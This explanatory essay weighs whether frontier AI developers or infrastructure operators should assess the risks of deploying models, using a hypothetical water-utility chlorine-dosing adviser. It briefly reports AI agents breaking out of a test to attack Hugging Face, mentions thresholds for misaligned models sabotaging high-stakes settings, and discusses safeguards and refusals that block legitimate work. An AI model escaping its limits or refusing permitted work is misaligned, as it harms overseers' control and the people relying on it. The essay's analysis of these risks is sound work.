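# Should frontier developers or infrastructure operators assess the risks of AI deployments?

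## What deployment-specific risk is and why capability thresholds miss it

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, summarising a maintenance log or suggesting a setting for a machine, though its maker did not build it for any one of them. When the organisation using it runs a water plant, a power grid or a hospital, a wrong answer can hurt people who have never heard of the model. How badly it hurts them depends partly on where the model is used: what the answer feeds into, who checks it, and what happens if nobody does.

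Deployment-specific risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from one model in one use at one site, with that site's controls in place. People disagree about who should assess it. The company that trained the model knows a good deal about how it fails but very little about the site, while the people who run the site know it well but know very little about how the model fails.

Safety engineering, which dates from about 1950, has long examined products where they are used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so its controls include a limit on the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy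 before they start work. McDermid and colleagues call this kind of analysis "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for the work of AI developers, who mostly test what a model can do and give less attention to where people will use it.

### Who controls what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models and offers them to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The developer controls a model's training, the tests before release, which requests the model refuses, the terms on which customers may use it, and when a new version replaces it.

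Plant operators often buy a product that another firm, called an integrator, has built on the developer's model. The integrator writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which plant data the model can read, and decides whether the model's output goes to a screen or straight to a machine.

The infrastructure operator runs the essential service and answers for its safety. It decides whether to buy the product, where to install it and who must approve the product's suggestions. It also controls the operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. An operator that builds its own tool on a developer's model is also the integrator.

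A sector regulator oversees all the operators of one kind of service. It sets limits, inspects, and can order changes, but does not run the equipment. The United States also has sector risk management agencies, the federal bodies that lead the protection of each infrastructure sector. A 2023 executive order directed them to assess the risks of AI to their sectors.

### How a capability threshold works

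Frontier developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. A developer describes a route to very great harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help, then identifies the ability that route depends on and tests the model for it. The threshold is the level of that ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

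OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying to new models in September 2026, covers three capabilities: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. For these models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

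OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. An accident at one water plant would usually fail both tests, because the damage would be too small and because utilities could already put the wrong amount of a chemical into their water long before they had language models.

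In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to cross that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that OpenAI then made the model less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests, arranged to monitor its activity for signs that it had broken through its safeguards, and planned to release it first to a limited group of users.

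Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The third covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, and the fourth covers misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in "high-stakes settings". There is no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For known weapons, the plan is to filter the model's inputs and outputs, control access, continually try to break the safeguards, and protect the model from theft. The research threshold brings much heavier security, detailed logs of AI development and outside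 review of Anthropic's published risk reports.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February, under an earlier version of its policy, that ruling out its AI-research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In November the evaluation nonprofit METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That finding is relevant but doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic measures the doubling against progress without significant AI help, not against the previous year's pace.

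McDermid and colleagues describe the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, which the company has since revised. That version set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The release measures became stricter in steps, from ordinary safety training and filters, to a structured argument that incidents would stay below a set number, to preventing all access to the capability.

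### Whether the frameworks reach the site

Anthropic's row on high-stakes settings comes closest to addressing where a model is used. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. But the sabotage must raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and Anthropic expects the row to apply in the near term mainly inside AI companies, with government and other high-stakes settings "down the line". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as unlikely in external use compared with internal use. Neither the row nor this rating covers an honest mistake about a chemical dose.

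OpenAI does consider whether severe harm could occur "in the context of deployment", taking its own safeguards into account. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework to better reflect "the environments in which they [future models] operate". By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described a safety review before each move from research to internal use to external use, which judges protections against the model's capabilities and access. Access does matter at a plant, since a model that can open a valve poses different risks from one that can only write about it. But external deployment is a single stage in this process, covering both a plant's billing office and its control room.

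These frameworks treat infrastructure as a target of attack. Google DeepMind's 2024 cyber level included automated attacks on critical national infrastructure, and OpenAI lists hacking industrial systems as one danger of a Critical model. Both companies were thinking of an attacker who uses a model against a water plant. They did not design their thresholds for a plant that buys the model and gets bad advice from it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they handle lesser harms by other means.

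Usage policies, the rules that customers accept, are one of those means. Anthropic revised its policy effective November 12, 2026. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), it said it had clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance and added controls for physical actions that its Claude models take autonomously. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, high-risk uses in health, law and finance now need a person with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, and a qualified person must watch autonomous actions and be able to stop them. These rules depend on how Claude is used, but Anthropic set them in advance for every customer, and someone at each site still has to work out whether having a person watch would be enough.

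### One model, two uses

A model that is below every capability threshold can still pose much more risk in one deployment than in another. In a hypothetical case, a water utility uses a general-purpose model to draft replies to customers who query their bills. The utility then buys a product from an integrator, built on the same model, that reads plant data and advises control-room staff on how much chlorine to add. Bad advice could lead staff to add too little, which leaves germs alive in the water, or too much, which can harm the people who drink it.

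Suppose that one answer in 200 is wrong in both uses. Real error rates would differ between tasks, and a test on billing letters would say little about chlorine; the case holds the rate equal so that only the setting changes. A rough estimate of the yearly loss is then

expected loss = answers per year × error rate × share of errors that get past the controls × cost of each.

Nobody checks the billing replies, and each wrong one costs $20 to correct. Staff catch 19 of every 20 wrong doses, and each one they miss costs $2 million in illness, emergency supplies and repairs. The last row of the table adds a fixed limit on the dosing pump, so only one in every 1,000 wrong doses gets through.

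| Use | Answers a year | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that get through | Cost of each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing replies, no check | 365,000 | 1,825 | 1,825 | $20 | $36,500 |
| Dosing advice, staff check | 3,650 | about 18 | about 0.9 | $2 million | $1,825,000 |
| Dosing advice, staff check and pump limit | 3,650 | about 18 | about 0.02 | $2 million | $36,500 |

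Moving the model from the billing office to the control room multiplies the expected loss by fifty, even though the model gives far fewer answers there. A limit on one pump then brings the expected loss back down. The model is the same in every row, so a developer that tested its capabilities in weapons, hacking and AI research would get the same results each time.

Although the top and bottom rows have equal totals, the billing office's loss comes from five small mistakes a day, and the control room's comes from one serious accident about every 55 years. A town may refuse to accept the risk of that accident even though the average loss is the same. The catch rates are also the least certain numbers in the table, because staff who have seen a long run of sensible suggestions may not read the next one closely.

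A crossed threshold doesn't help the utility much either. If the next version of the model reaches a cyber threshold and the developer adds filters and monitoring, the advice on chlorine gets no more accurate and may become less dependable. An OpenAI vice president quoted by Business Standard warned that Astra's extra security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". An interruption would be an annoyance in a billing office, but if control-room staff have come to rely on the adviser, the utility also has to plan for interruptions.

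### The steps of a risk assessment

A site assessment, the analysis that would catch all this, has five steps, and the facts for them lie in different hands.

| Step | In the dosing case | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Too much chlorine, too little, advice based on a dead sensor | Mainly the operator; the integrator for faults in the data links; the developer for unusual ways the model fails |
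| Estimate likelihood | How often the advice is wrong, and how often staff would act on it | The developer for the model, the integrator for the finished product, the operator for its staff |
| Estimate consequences | Who drinks the water, and how soon it reaches them | The operator; the regulator for accidents at other plants |
| Choose controls | A pump limit, a second sensor, narrower instructions, a better model | Each party for the controls it can change |
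| Accept or reject the remaining risk | Run the product, restrict it or switch it off | The operator, within the regulator's limits |

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate, which closely resembles the water utility's problem. Engineers have standard methods for tracing hazards. A fault tree works down from the hazard to the failures that could combine to cause it, while a failure modes and effects analysis works up from a component's known failures to their effect on the whole system. A fault tree for the chlorine case would begin with facts the utility has, but at least one branch would end with a question about the model that only its developer or extensive testing could answer.

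Likelihood is hard to estimate because three parties each hold part of the information needed, and official assessors have left this step unfinished. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, covers the 17 assessments that sector risk management agencies made under the executive order. All of them identified uses of AI, but none included a measure that combined how much harm an event would do with how probable it was. Without a level of risk, the agencies could not fully match remedies to risks. This suggests that the work goes undone when nobody spells it out, but it is poor evidence that the work is impossible, because the agencies had only 90 days and the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security did not fully cover these steps. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation to fix the guidance as open, with completion expected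 in March 2027. The assessments also covered whole sectors, while a utility would need one for a single plant.

In many industries the finished analysis is presented as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases into its process for developing and releasing models. A utility told that a model has a safety case should ask which setting the argument covers.

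### Assessing, reducing and paying

People often conflate three duties when they argue about who is "responsible" for AI in infrastructure. Assessing a risk means finding out how large it is. Reducing it means changing something, such as the model, the product, the pump or the staffing. Paying means bearing the cost after harm occurs.

Assessing a risk, reducing it and paying for the harm can fall to different parties. At the water utility, the operator might assess the dosing adviser, the integrator might be able to reduce the risk most easily by capping the dose its product can suggest, and a contract might make the developer liable for part of the cost of an accident. Someone can think developers should pay for such an accident and still think they are the wrong people to inspect a chlorine store. Being able to assess a risk also doesn't mean being able to fix it. A utility may discover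 that the adviser suggests a different dose when staff reword the same question, but it cannot retrain the model. It can add a check, complain to the integrator or stop using the product.

The duties do affect one another, since a party that expects to pay has a reason to care what an assessment finds, but statutes and official guidance do not always assign all three to the same party. The dispute here is over the duty to assess, on which there are three main positions. Some would assign it to infrastructure operators, arguing that safety depends on more than the model and that only the operator knows the site. Others would assign it to frontier developers, who know how the model fails and can correct a fault once for every customer. A third group would have each party assess what it knows and share the results in a form the others can use.

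## The case for assessment by operators

A model running in a developer's data centre can poison a water plant's customers only through equipment such as the plant's pumps, and the plant's managers decide how much influence the model has over that equipment. Supporters of assessment by operators therefore argue that testing the model examines only one component, and that only the operator can examine the whole system. Some of their arguments show only that a developer's tests can't establish whether a deployment is safe, which is a weaker conclusion than that the operator should do the assessing.

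### Safety questions about a model alone

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions mean little without a context. The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and what they do next. The model doesn't have that information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it, so the model cannot reliably refuse the right requests. Its developer has to choose between a strict model that turns away a lot of ordinary work and a lenient one that helps some people do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model.

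Their clearest example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be ordinary, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse marketing emails too. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses work better because they act where the attack arrives.

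They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Instructions for making pathogens were already online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would need answered concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Better models could weaken this example more than the others, because it rests partly on a judgement from early 2024 that models add little to what anyone can find online. Their disinformation example depends less on model capability. They cite research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still summarise true stories for someone who later adds the misleading part.

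Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, and a model should not reproduce copyrighted text it has memorised. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because people would lose much less than if it blocked emails.

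Narayanan and Kapoor's argument carries over to a water plant less than people who quote the essay's title tend to assume. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also set aside harms from relying too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. They say studying the model makes sense for those harms, and cite an investigation that found most models often answered election questions wrongly. Control-room staff who follow bad advice about chlorine look much more like people who rely on flawed medical advice than like the target of a phishing email.

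The premise that the model lacks context may also not hold at a plant, where nobody is hiding anything from the model and an integrator can give it the tank levels and sensor readings. But the developer didn't have that information when it tested the model before release, so its tests don't cover the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor want independent third parties to lead adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm), because a developer would rather not have to admit that its own model can be turned into a powerful attack tool. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear part of the cost of harmful uses. Their argument is mostly about where to reduce risk, and it leaves open whether operators or someone else should measure it.

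Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the essay made important points but that its title went too far. He would apply each safety measure at the place in the deployment cycle where it will do the most good, which may be the model, the surrounding system or the site. Finding that place takes skill and care, and he thinks blanket rules in favour of one level are unhelpful. A law teacher commenting on AI Snake Oil noted that people can misuse planes and drugs, yet governments still require both to be safe in ordinary use, and perhaps in slightly careless use.

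O'Keefe's criterion gives sensible answers in the dosing case. If the adviser suggests a different dose when staff reword the question, the best remedy is probably a better model. If the worry is a single huge dose, the best remedy is a limit on the pump, which works whatever the model suggests. These answers refute the claim that safety is never a property of the model, but not the claim that a test of the model cannot show a particular deployment to be safe. However, because the criterion is about fixes, assessors can't apply it until they know what is wrong. Finding out may take a visit to the plant, even when the remedy is a better model.

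### Hazards in a place

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends harm. They define a hazard as a situation, which includes people, equipment and a location. The instruction "Add 4 milligrams per litre" has no effect until it reaches someone who can adjust the dose. Whether it is then dangerous depends on the water, the pump and how soon anyone would notice a problem.

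The right controls depend on where a system is used. McDermid and colleagues' humanoid robot needs a force limit in a care home and an off switch for maintenance staff in a factory. If the manufacturer gave every robot the force limit, it might leave them too weak for factory work, and it still wouldn't have ensured that the maintenance crew used the switch. More thorough testing on the manufacturer's premises wouldn't solve this, because the relevant facts are about the residents and the crew.

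*On the Meaning of AI Safety* sets out the general principle that safety is a property of the whole system, "inherently sensitive to its context". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) applies this principle to frontier models. Its balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) approach calls for the same systematic treatment of safety whether the AI does one narrow job or many. It also keeps the long-standing engineering rule that effort should be proportionate to risk, so an operator could reasonably spend an afternoon assessing the billing assistant and several months assessing the dosing adviser.

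General-purpose models differ from robots in that the same failure can occur at many different sites. A model that invents a sensor reading may do so in a water plant, a hospital and an insurance office, and an engineer can discover this tendency without visiting any of them. But the tendency creates a hazard only where someone acts on the invented reading, and the severity will still differ between the three sites. The engineers' premise therefore holds for general-purpose models too, and it requires an assessor who knows the site. That is usually the operator, but it could be an outside engineer with access to the plant, or even a developer's employee who spends long enough there.

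### What tests of the model leave out

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, looked for evidence of this gap in the tests that AI researchers use. Their subject is alignment, roughly how well a system does what people want from it. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the trained model, S is what someone has built around it (its instructions, memory, tools and screen layout) and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. A test that examines only M cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

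They illustrate this with two hypothetical medical advisers built on one model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two will behave differently with the same patient, and no test of the shared model could reveal this difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then had two trained coders, neither of them an author, examine 11 well-known benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The coders later added five more. They scored each benchmark on eight qualities that matter when people work with a system, giving 0 if the quality was absent, 1 if the benchmark touched on it and 2 if it measured it directly. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. Fifteen scored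 0 for whether the user can steer how the model reaches an answer. The exception was τ-bench, which tests models that use software tools under a company's rules. It was also the only benchmark to score 2 for realistic working conditions.

The coders agreed on most scores, but the rules were strict. One coder wanted to give the HELM benchmark a point for its measures of explanation. The other thought those measures served researchers, not users, and the lower score stood. The sample also consists of published benchmarks that the team chose as relevant to its argument. The sample shows that widely used tests leave out things an operator would want to know. It can't show what developers test privately, or that developers would be unable to test these things.

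The team also ran an experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, the older GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set asked for a plain answer. Another told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. Coders who didn't know which instructions lay behind each transcript scored how well the answers supported checking, again from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 questions that left out something important:

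| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Claude went from rarely helping users check an answer to always doing so. GPT-4o did not improve. Llama did worse, but its differences across the four sets of instructions could be due to chance, since each cell had 12 answers.

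This is good evidence that a product built on a model can behave quite differently from the model with plain instructions. It is weaker evidence for assessment by operators than the paper's title suggests, because the experiment changed only the instructions, which an integrator often writes. The team kept the context roughly constant, so they did not measure how much the site matters. The coders judged transcripts for signs of helpfulness, but nobody measured whether real users caught more mistakes.

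The results also pose a problem for operators. If a utility finds wording that makes its adviser list the readings it relied on, that wording may stop working when the developer replaces the model. The utility cannot predict this from its knowledge of the plant, so it would have to test again.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also answer the objection that organisations already monitor the systems they use. They say that figures such as response times and completed tasks show whether a system meets the organisation's goals, but may not show whether users can verify what the system tells them. A utility could have excellent figures for its dosing adviser and still know little about whether the adviser is safe.

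They go too far when they describe evidence about a model as an upper bound on what anyone can claim about the deployed system. Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 with better instructions, so a system can do better or worse than a test with plain instructions would suggest. This should matter to operators, who add controls to make a plant safer than the model inside it.

### Control over the system

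The operator can refuse to connect the adviser to the pump, and it sets how long staff have to consider a dose before approving it. It decides what the plant does when advice is missing or looks wrong, such as holding the last safe setting or going back to manual dosing. It can also switch the adviser off without asking permission or first working out why it failed.

These choices can matter more than anything about the model, as the pump limit did in the chlorine example. An outside assessor would have to guess whether the limit was there, whether it worked and whether someone had raised it last winter because the source water changed. The operator can send a technician to check. It can also quickly estimate the risk, add a control and estimate again. If one organisation estimated the risk and another chose the controls, they would have to consult each other every time.

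One objection is that the operator doesn't control everything. The developer can replace the model, and an integrator may have written the instructions. The control the operator does have can also be weaker than it looks. An off switch is of little use if the staff who remember how to dose by hand have retired. People checking the system's output need enough time and information to disagree with it, and the experiment with three models suggests that how much the system helps them varies with both its instructions and the underlying model.

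An operator controls its own safeguards and has a strong claim to assess them, because nobody else can keep that assessment up to date. But this control doesn't give the operator knowledge of the model, so it still relies on the developer to find flaws in the model itself.

### Answering to a regulator and the public

A water utility answers to its regulator and its customers for the quality of its water, whether or not it uses AI. Supporters of assessment by operators argue that the utility should therefore assess the AI's risks too. If a developer made the assessment, the utility would have to defend to its regulator an analysis it had not done and might not understand. The utility can also compare the risks of an AI adviser with the plant's other dangers, such as an old valve or a shortage of night staff, and spend its money on the worst of them.

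Terren (2025), who studies systemic resilience at the University of Antwerp, gives this argument some support in *Beyond Safe Models*. Terren argues that much of the risk from AI comes from the institutions that deploy it. For example, one hiring system ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. It had inherited the bias from earlier hiring decisions, and the employer used it without meaningful oversight or a way for candidates to contest the result. Terren wants assessors to ask what an institution's incentives reward, whether it is ready to manage the technology, who is accountable, and whether anyone will notice new risks after the system goes live.

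All four questions are about the deployer, so no one can answer them by testing the model. But an operator may answer them badly about itself. A utility that bought the adviser so it could run the night shift with fewer people has a reason to conclude that fewer people are enough. Terren also doubts that every deployer has the means to answer them, and contrasts a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool. Some small utilities may be more like the platform.

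These doubts are a good reason to have someone independent review the operator's assessment, but not to have the developer write it. The developer wants to sell the model and knows even less than the operator about the night shift.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people cling to the idea of a safe model partly because it would make blame easy to assign, since the developer would be liable only if its guarantee failed. But a rule that made operators solely responsible for safety would be just as convenient for developers, because a company that knew about a dangerous fault could reply to every complaint that safety depends on context.

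The part of this case that holds up is the claim that one identifiable organisation should answer to the public for the finished assessment. In most infrastructure, that organisation is the operator. It can answer for the whole assessment without having produced every part, just as hospitals answer for the medicines they give without running their own drug trials.

### Failures the operator has not seen

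An operator's engineers can't inspect the model, and they see only the failures that occur at their own plant. A critic can fairly ask how they would estimate the chance of a failure they have never seen.

Part of the answer is that the operator can turn the question round. It can decide how often it would tolerate an accident and then calculate how bad the model may be:

highest acceptable error rate = accidents tolerated per year ÷ (answers per year × share of errors that get past the controls).

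Say the utility in the earlier example would accept one serious dosing accident in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. It can let the adviser run for a while without acting on its suggestions, and have staff mark each one right or wrong. A standard statistical rule then helps. If a system gives n answers in a row without an error, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n, provided that errors occur independently and conditions stay the same. At ten answers a day, the utility would need trials of these lengths:

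| Controls | Errors that get through | Highest acceptable error rate | Correct answers needed in a row | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3,650 | about 11,000 | 3 years |
| Staff check and pump limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 73 | about 220 | 3 weeks |

The utility can't realistically find out whether the adviser is good enough unless the limit is in place, in which case the trial takes three weeks, or somewhat longer if a wrong answer turns up. The operator's control over the pump therefore makes assessment much easier, which is a better argument for assessment by operators than ownership of the pump alone. A control that prevents the equipment from delivering a harmful dose, high or low, can even make the adviser's error rate almost irrelevant.

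But the rule's conditions are hard to meet. Three quiet weeks in June contain no frozen pipes and perhaps no failed sensors, and the adviser may go wrong in just those situations. Errors can also cluster, so a fault that didn't appear in 220 answers may appear in 30 of the next 40, after the staff have learned to trust the adviser. If the developer changes the model, the utility has to start counting again, and it might not know that unless someone tells it.

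Many uses also lack anything like a pump limit. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first can't restrict it to harmless answers, because putting any seriously ill patient last could be fatal. The hospital can run a trial and keep a nurse in charge, but a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 10,000 patients will probably not appear in a trial of a few hundred. To plan for that mistake, the hospital needs to know what the developer has seen in its tests and heard from other customers.

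## The case for assessment by frontier developers

Supporters of assessment by frontier developers argue first that a developer can recognise rare mistakes that recur across its customers. A hospital that tries out a model on 300 patients has about a 3% chance of seeing a mistake that the model makes once in 10,000 cases. If 200 hospitals run the same trial, there will be about six such mistakes in total, and the developer may be the only organisation that can notice they are all the same. Supporters add that a developer can change the model for every customer at once, that it knows which industries it sells to, and that its models can harm operators that never bought them.

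### What the developer can see

A developer knows what it trained the model on, which behaviour it rewarded and which faults it tried to remove. It has the results of its internal tests and, if it runs the model on its own computers, can monitor how customers use the model. Operators have almost none of this information. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that even firms that modify a model may lack the access or information to find the risks they have added.

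Even the developer doesn't fully understand the model. Its behavior depends on a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by programmers. People mostly can't tell from the weights what the model will do. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that developers often struggle to discover everything a model can do before they release it. People may find the best ways of drawing out an ability only afterwards.

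Reports from customers could fill part of this gap, and a developer can hear from far more customers than any one hospital can. But a hospital has to recognise a mistake before it can report it. If hospitals reported only one mistake in ten, the developer in this example would more likely than not receive no report at all. Its own logs might contain the list on which the model ranked a patient last, but not the fact that she had a heart attack in the waiting room, so it needs operators to report what happened to patients.

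### When the model changes

Without a limit on the pump, the water utility needed about three years to test its dosing adviser at ten answers a day. If the developer replaces the model every six months, the utility will have marked about 1,800 of the 11,000 answers it needs before it has to start again. With the pump limit, a trial takes three weeks, so the utility could finish testing each model before it is replaced, but it would spend six weeks of every year on trials. Every other utility using the model would have to do the same.

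Ramakrishnan describes a developer's control over its model mostly as a safety benefit. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can watch the model's behaviour, correct new flaws and cut off users who misuse it, none of which it can do after publishing the weights for anyone to download. But a developer that can correct a flaw for every customer overnight can also introduce one just as quickly. It seems reasonable to expect the developer to find out what a change will do before making it.

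The developer can check how a new version of its model differs from the old one more easily than anyone else, because it has the new version first. It could put the same questions to both versions, including questions from utilities, and report where the answers differ. It could also warn customers of the change in advance and keep the old version running while they repeat their trials.

This is a good argument for making developers assess changes to their models, but not the effects of those changes at a plant. Comparing the old and new models might show that the new one recommends slightly more chlorine in cold weather, but the utility would still have to work out whether that matters at its plant. The argument also depends on who runs the model. A utility that has downloaded its own copy gets no unexpected updates, but it also gets no fixes unless it installs them.

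### Foreseeable uses and negligence

A developer that advertises its model to water utilities can foresee that one of them will use it. Foreseeability matters both morally and legally. Under American negligence law, an injured person can recover damages by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and that this failure caused the injury. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of liability for accidental injury that clearly applies to AI developers now, and argues that it should remain the main one.

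Many legal scholars would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that general-purpose models produce large benefits that their developers don't get paid for. If a developer had to pay for every harm while collecting only some of the benefits, it would hold back useful abilities. For example, its model might refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine far more often than it should, because a few people could use the answers to harm themselves. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if its decision to let the model answer was unreasonable.

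He also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the developer might avoid liability by choosing the safer release, because a jury could decide that it had taken reasonable care.

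The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that only products designed for particular customers should create liability, not the general models underneath them. If courts agreed, a developer could leave the dosing adviser entirely to the integrator and the utility. Ramakrishnan finds this indefensible in law and in principle. But he doesn't settle how much liability developers should bear when other people misuse or badly modify their models, and his examples suggest that the duty stops well short of assessing each customer's plans.

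In one example, a developer gives a university a copy of its model, and the university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Courts have taken a similar view of companies whose sound parts other manufacturers build into defective products, partly because no company could insure against the hazards of every product that might contain its parts. A general-purpose model inside a dosing adviser is much like such a part.

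The developer's position is weaker when the model plainly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan contrasts a medical chatbot that invents obviously false information with one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction without further evidence, but he thinks automatic liability for every wrong diagnosis would discourage companies from offering a valuable service. In the water plant example, his distinction would make the developer more responsible if the adviser invented a sensor reading than if it recommended a normal dose without data showing that the plant had started drawing from a different river that week.

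An injured customer would also have to show that the missing assessment caused the injury. If assessing the plant wouldn't have revealed the problem, the developer's failure to do so didn't cause the injury. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when a defendant was clearly careless.

Because a developer's duty depends partly on what it can foresee, the duty should grow with what it knows about a use. A developer that sells access to anyone who signs up knows little, while one that signs a contract to supply a chlorine adviser knows exactly what the model is for. Ramakrishnan quotes a Pennsylvania court that described a drug company's duty as ranging from warning of a danger, to giving a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market. By analogy, a developer that supplied a chlorine adviser might have to test the model on dosing questions, warn that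 it sometimes invents readings, or refuse to sell it for this use, none of which would require inspecting the operator's pumps.

Negligence law is also a clumsy way to encourage risk assessment. Courts get involved only after an injury, and a developer that tests thoroughly creates records that a plaintiff can use to prove it knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that this will discourage developers from investigating risks that only they are in a position to find. He therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate properly. He argues strongly for holding developers accountable for examining their models, but his article offers little support for letting them judge the results.

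### Firms that modify the model

Lawmakers regulating general-purpose AI, notably in the European Union, started with the companies that train the models. Williams and colleagues think this was a sensible place to start, because these companies generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively. Downstream developers, the firms and individuals that modify someone else's model, are numerous and varied. Rules for all of them could be hard to enforce and could stifle small firms.

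The drawback is that a later modification can undo what the first developer did. A firm that retrains a model or builds new software around it may make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards, perhaps without intending to. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons, and another firm might then override that training. The first developer's test results would no longer apply to the model in the product.

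Williams and colleagues consider placing duties directly on some downstream developers, ideally only those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These firms might have to report risks and incidents, and test their modified models for new dangerous capabilities so that they could add safeguards. The paper also considers requiring the original developer to build in protections and restrict how others can modify its model. That would keep the rules focused on a few large companies, but those companies might restrict modification too much, and a regulator might have no way to step in when their protections failed. Governments could also just issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

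One proposal is to give guidance to both original and downstream developers, and to have any rules for original developers cover the risks from modification. It would add duties for downstream developers later if those firms could still raise the risk too far. This position is cautious, and it depends on how much risk would remain once the original developers had done their part, which nobody has measured well yet.

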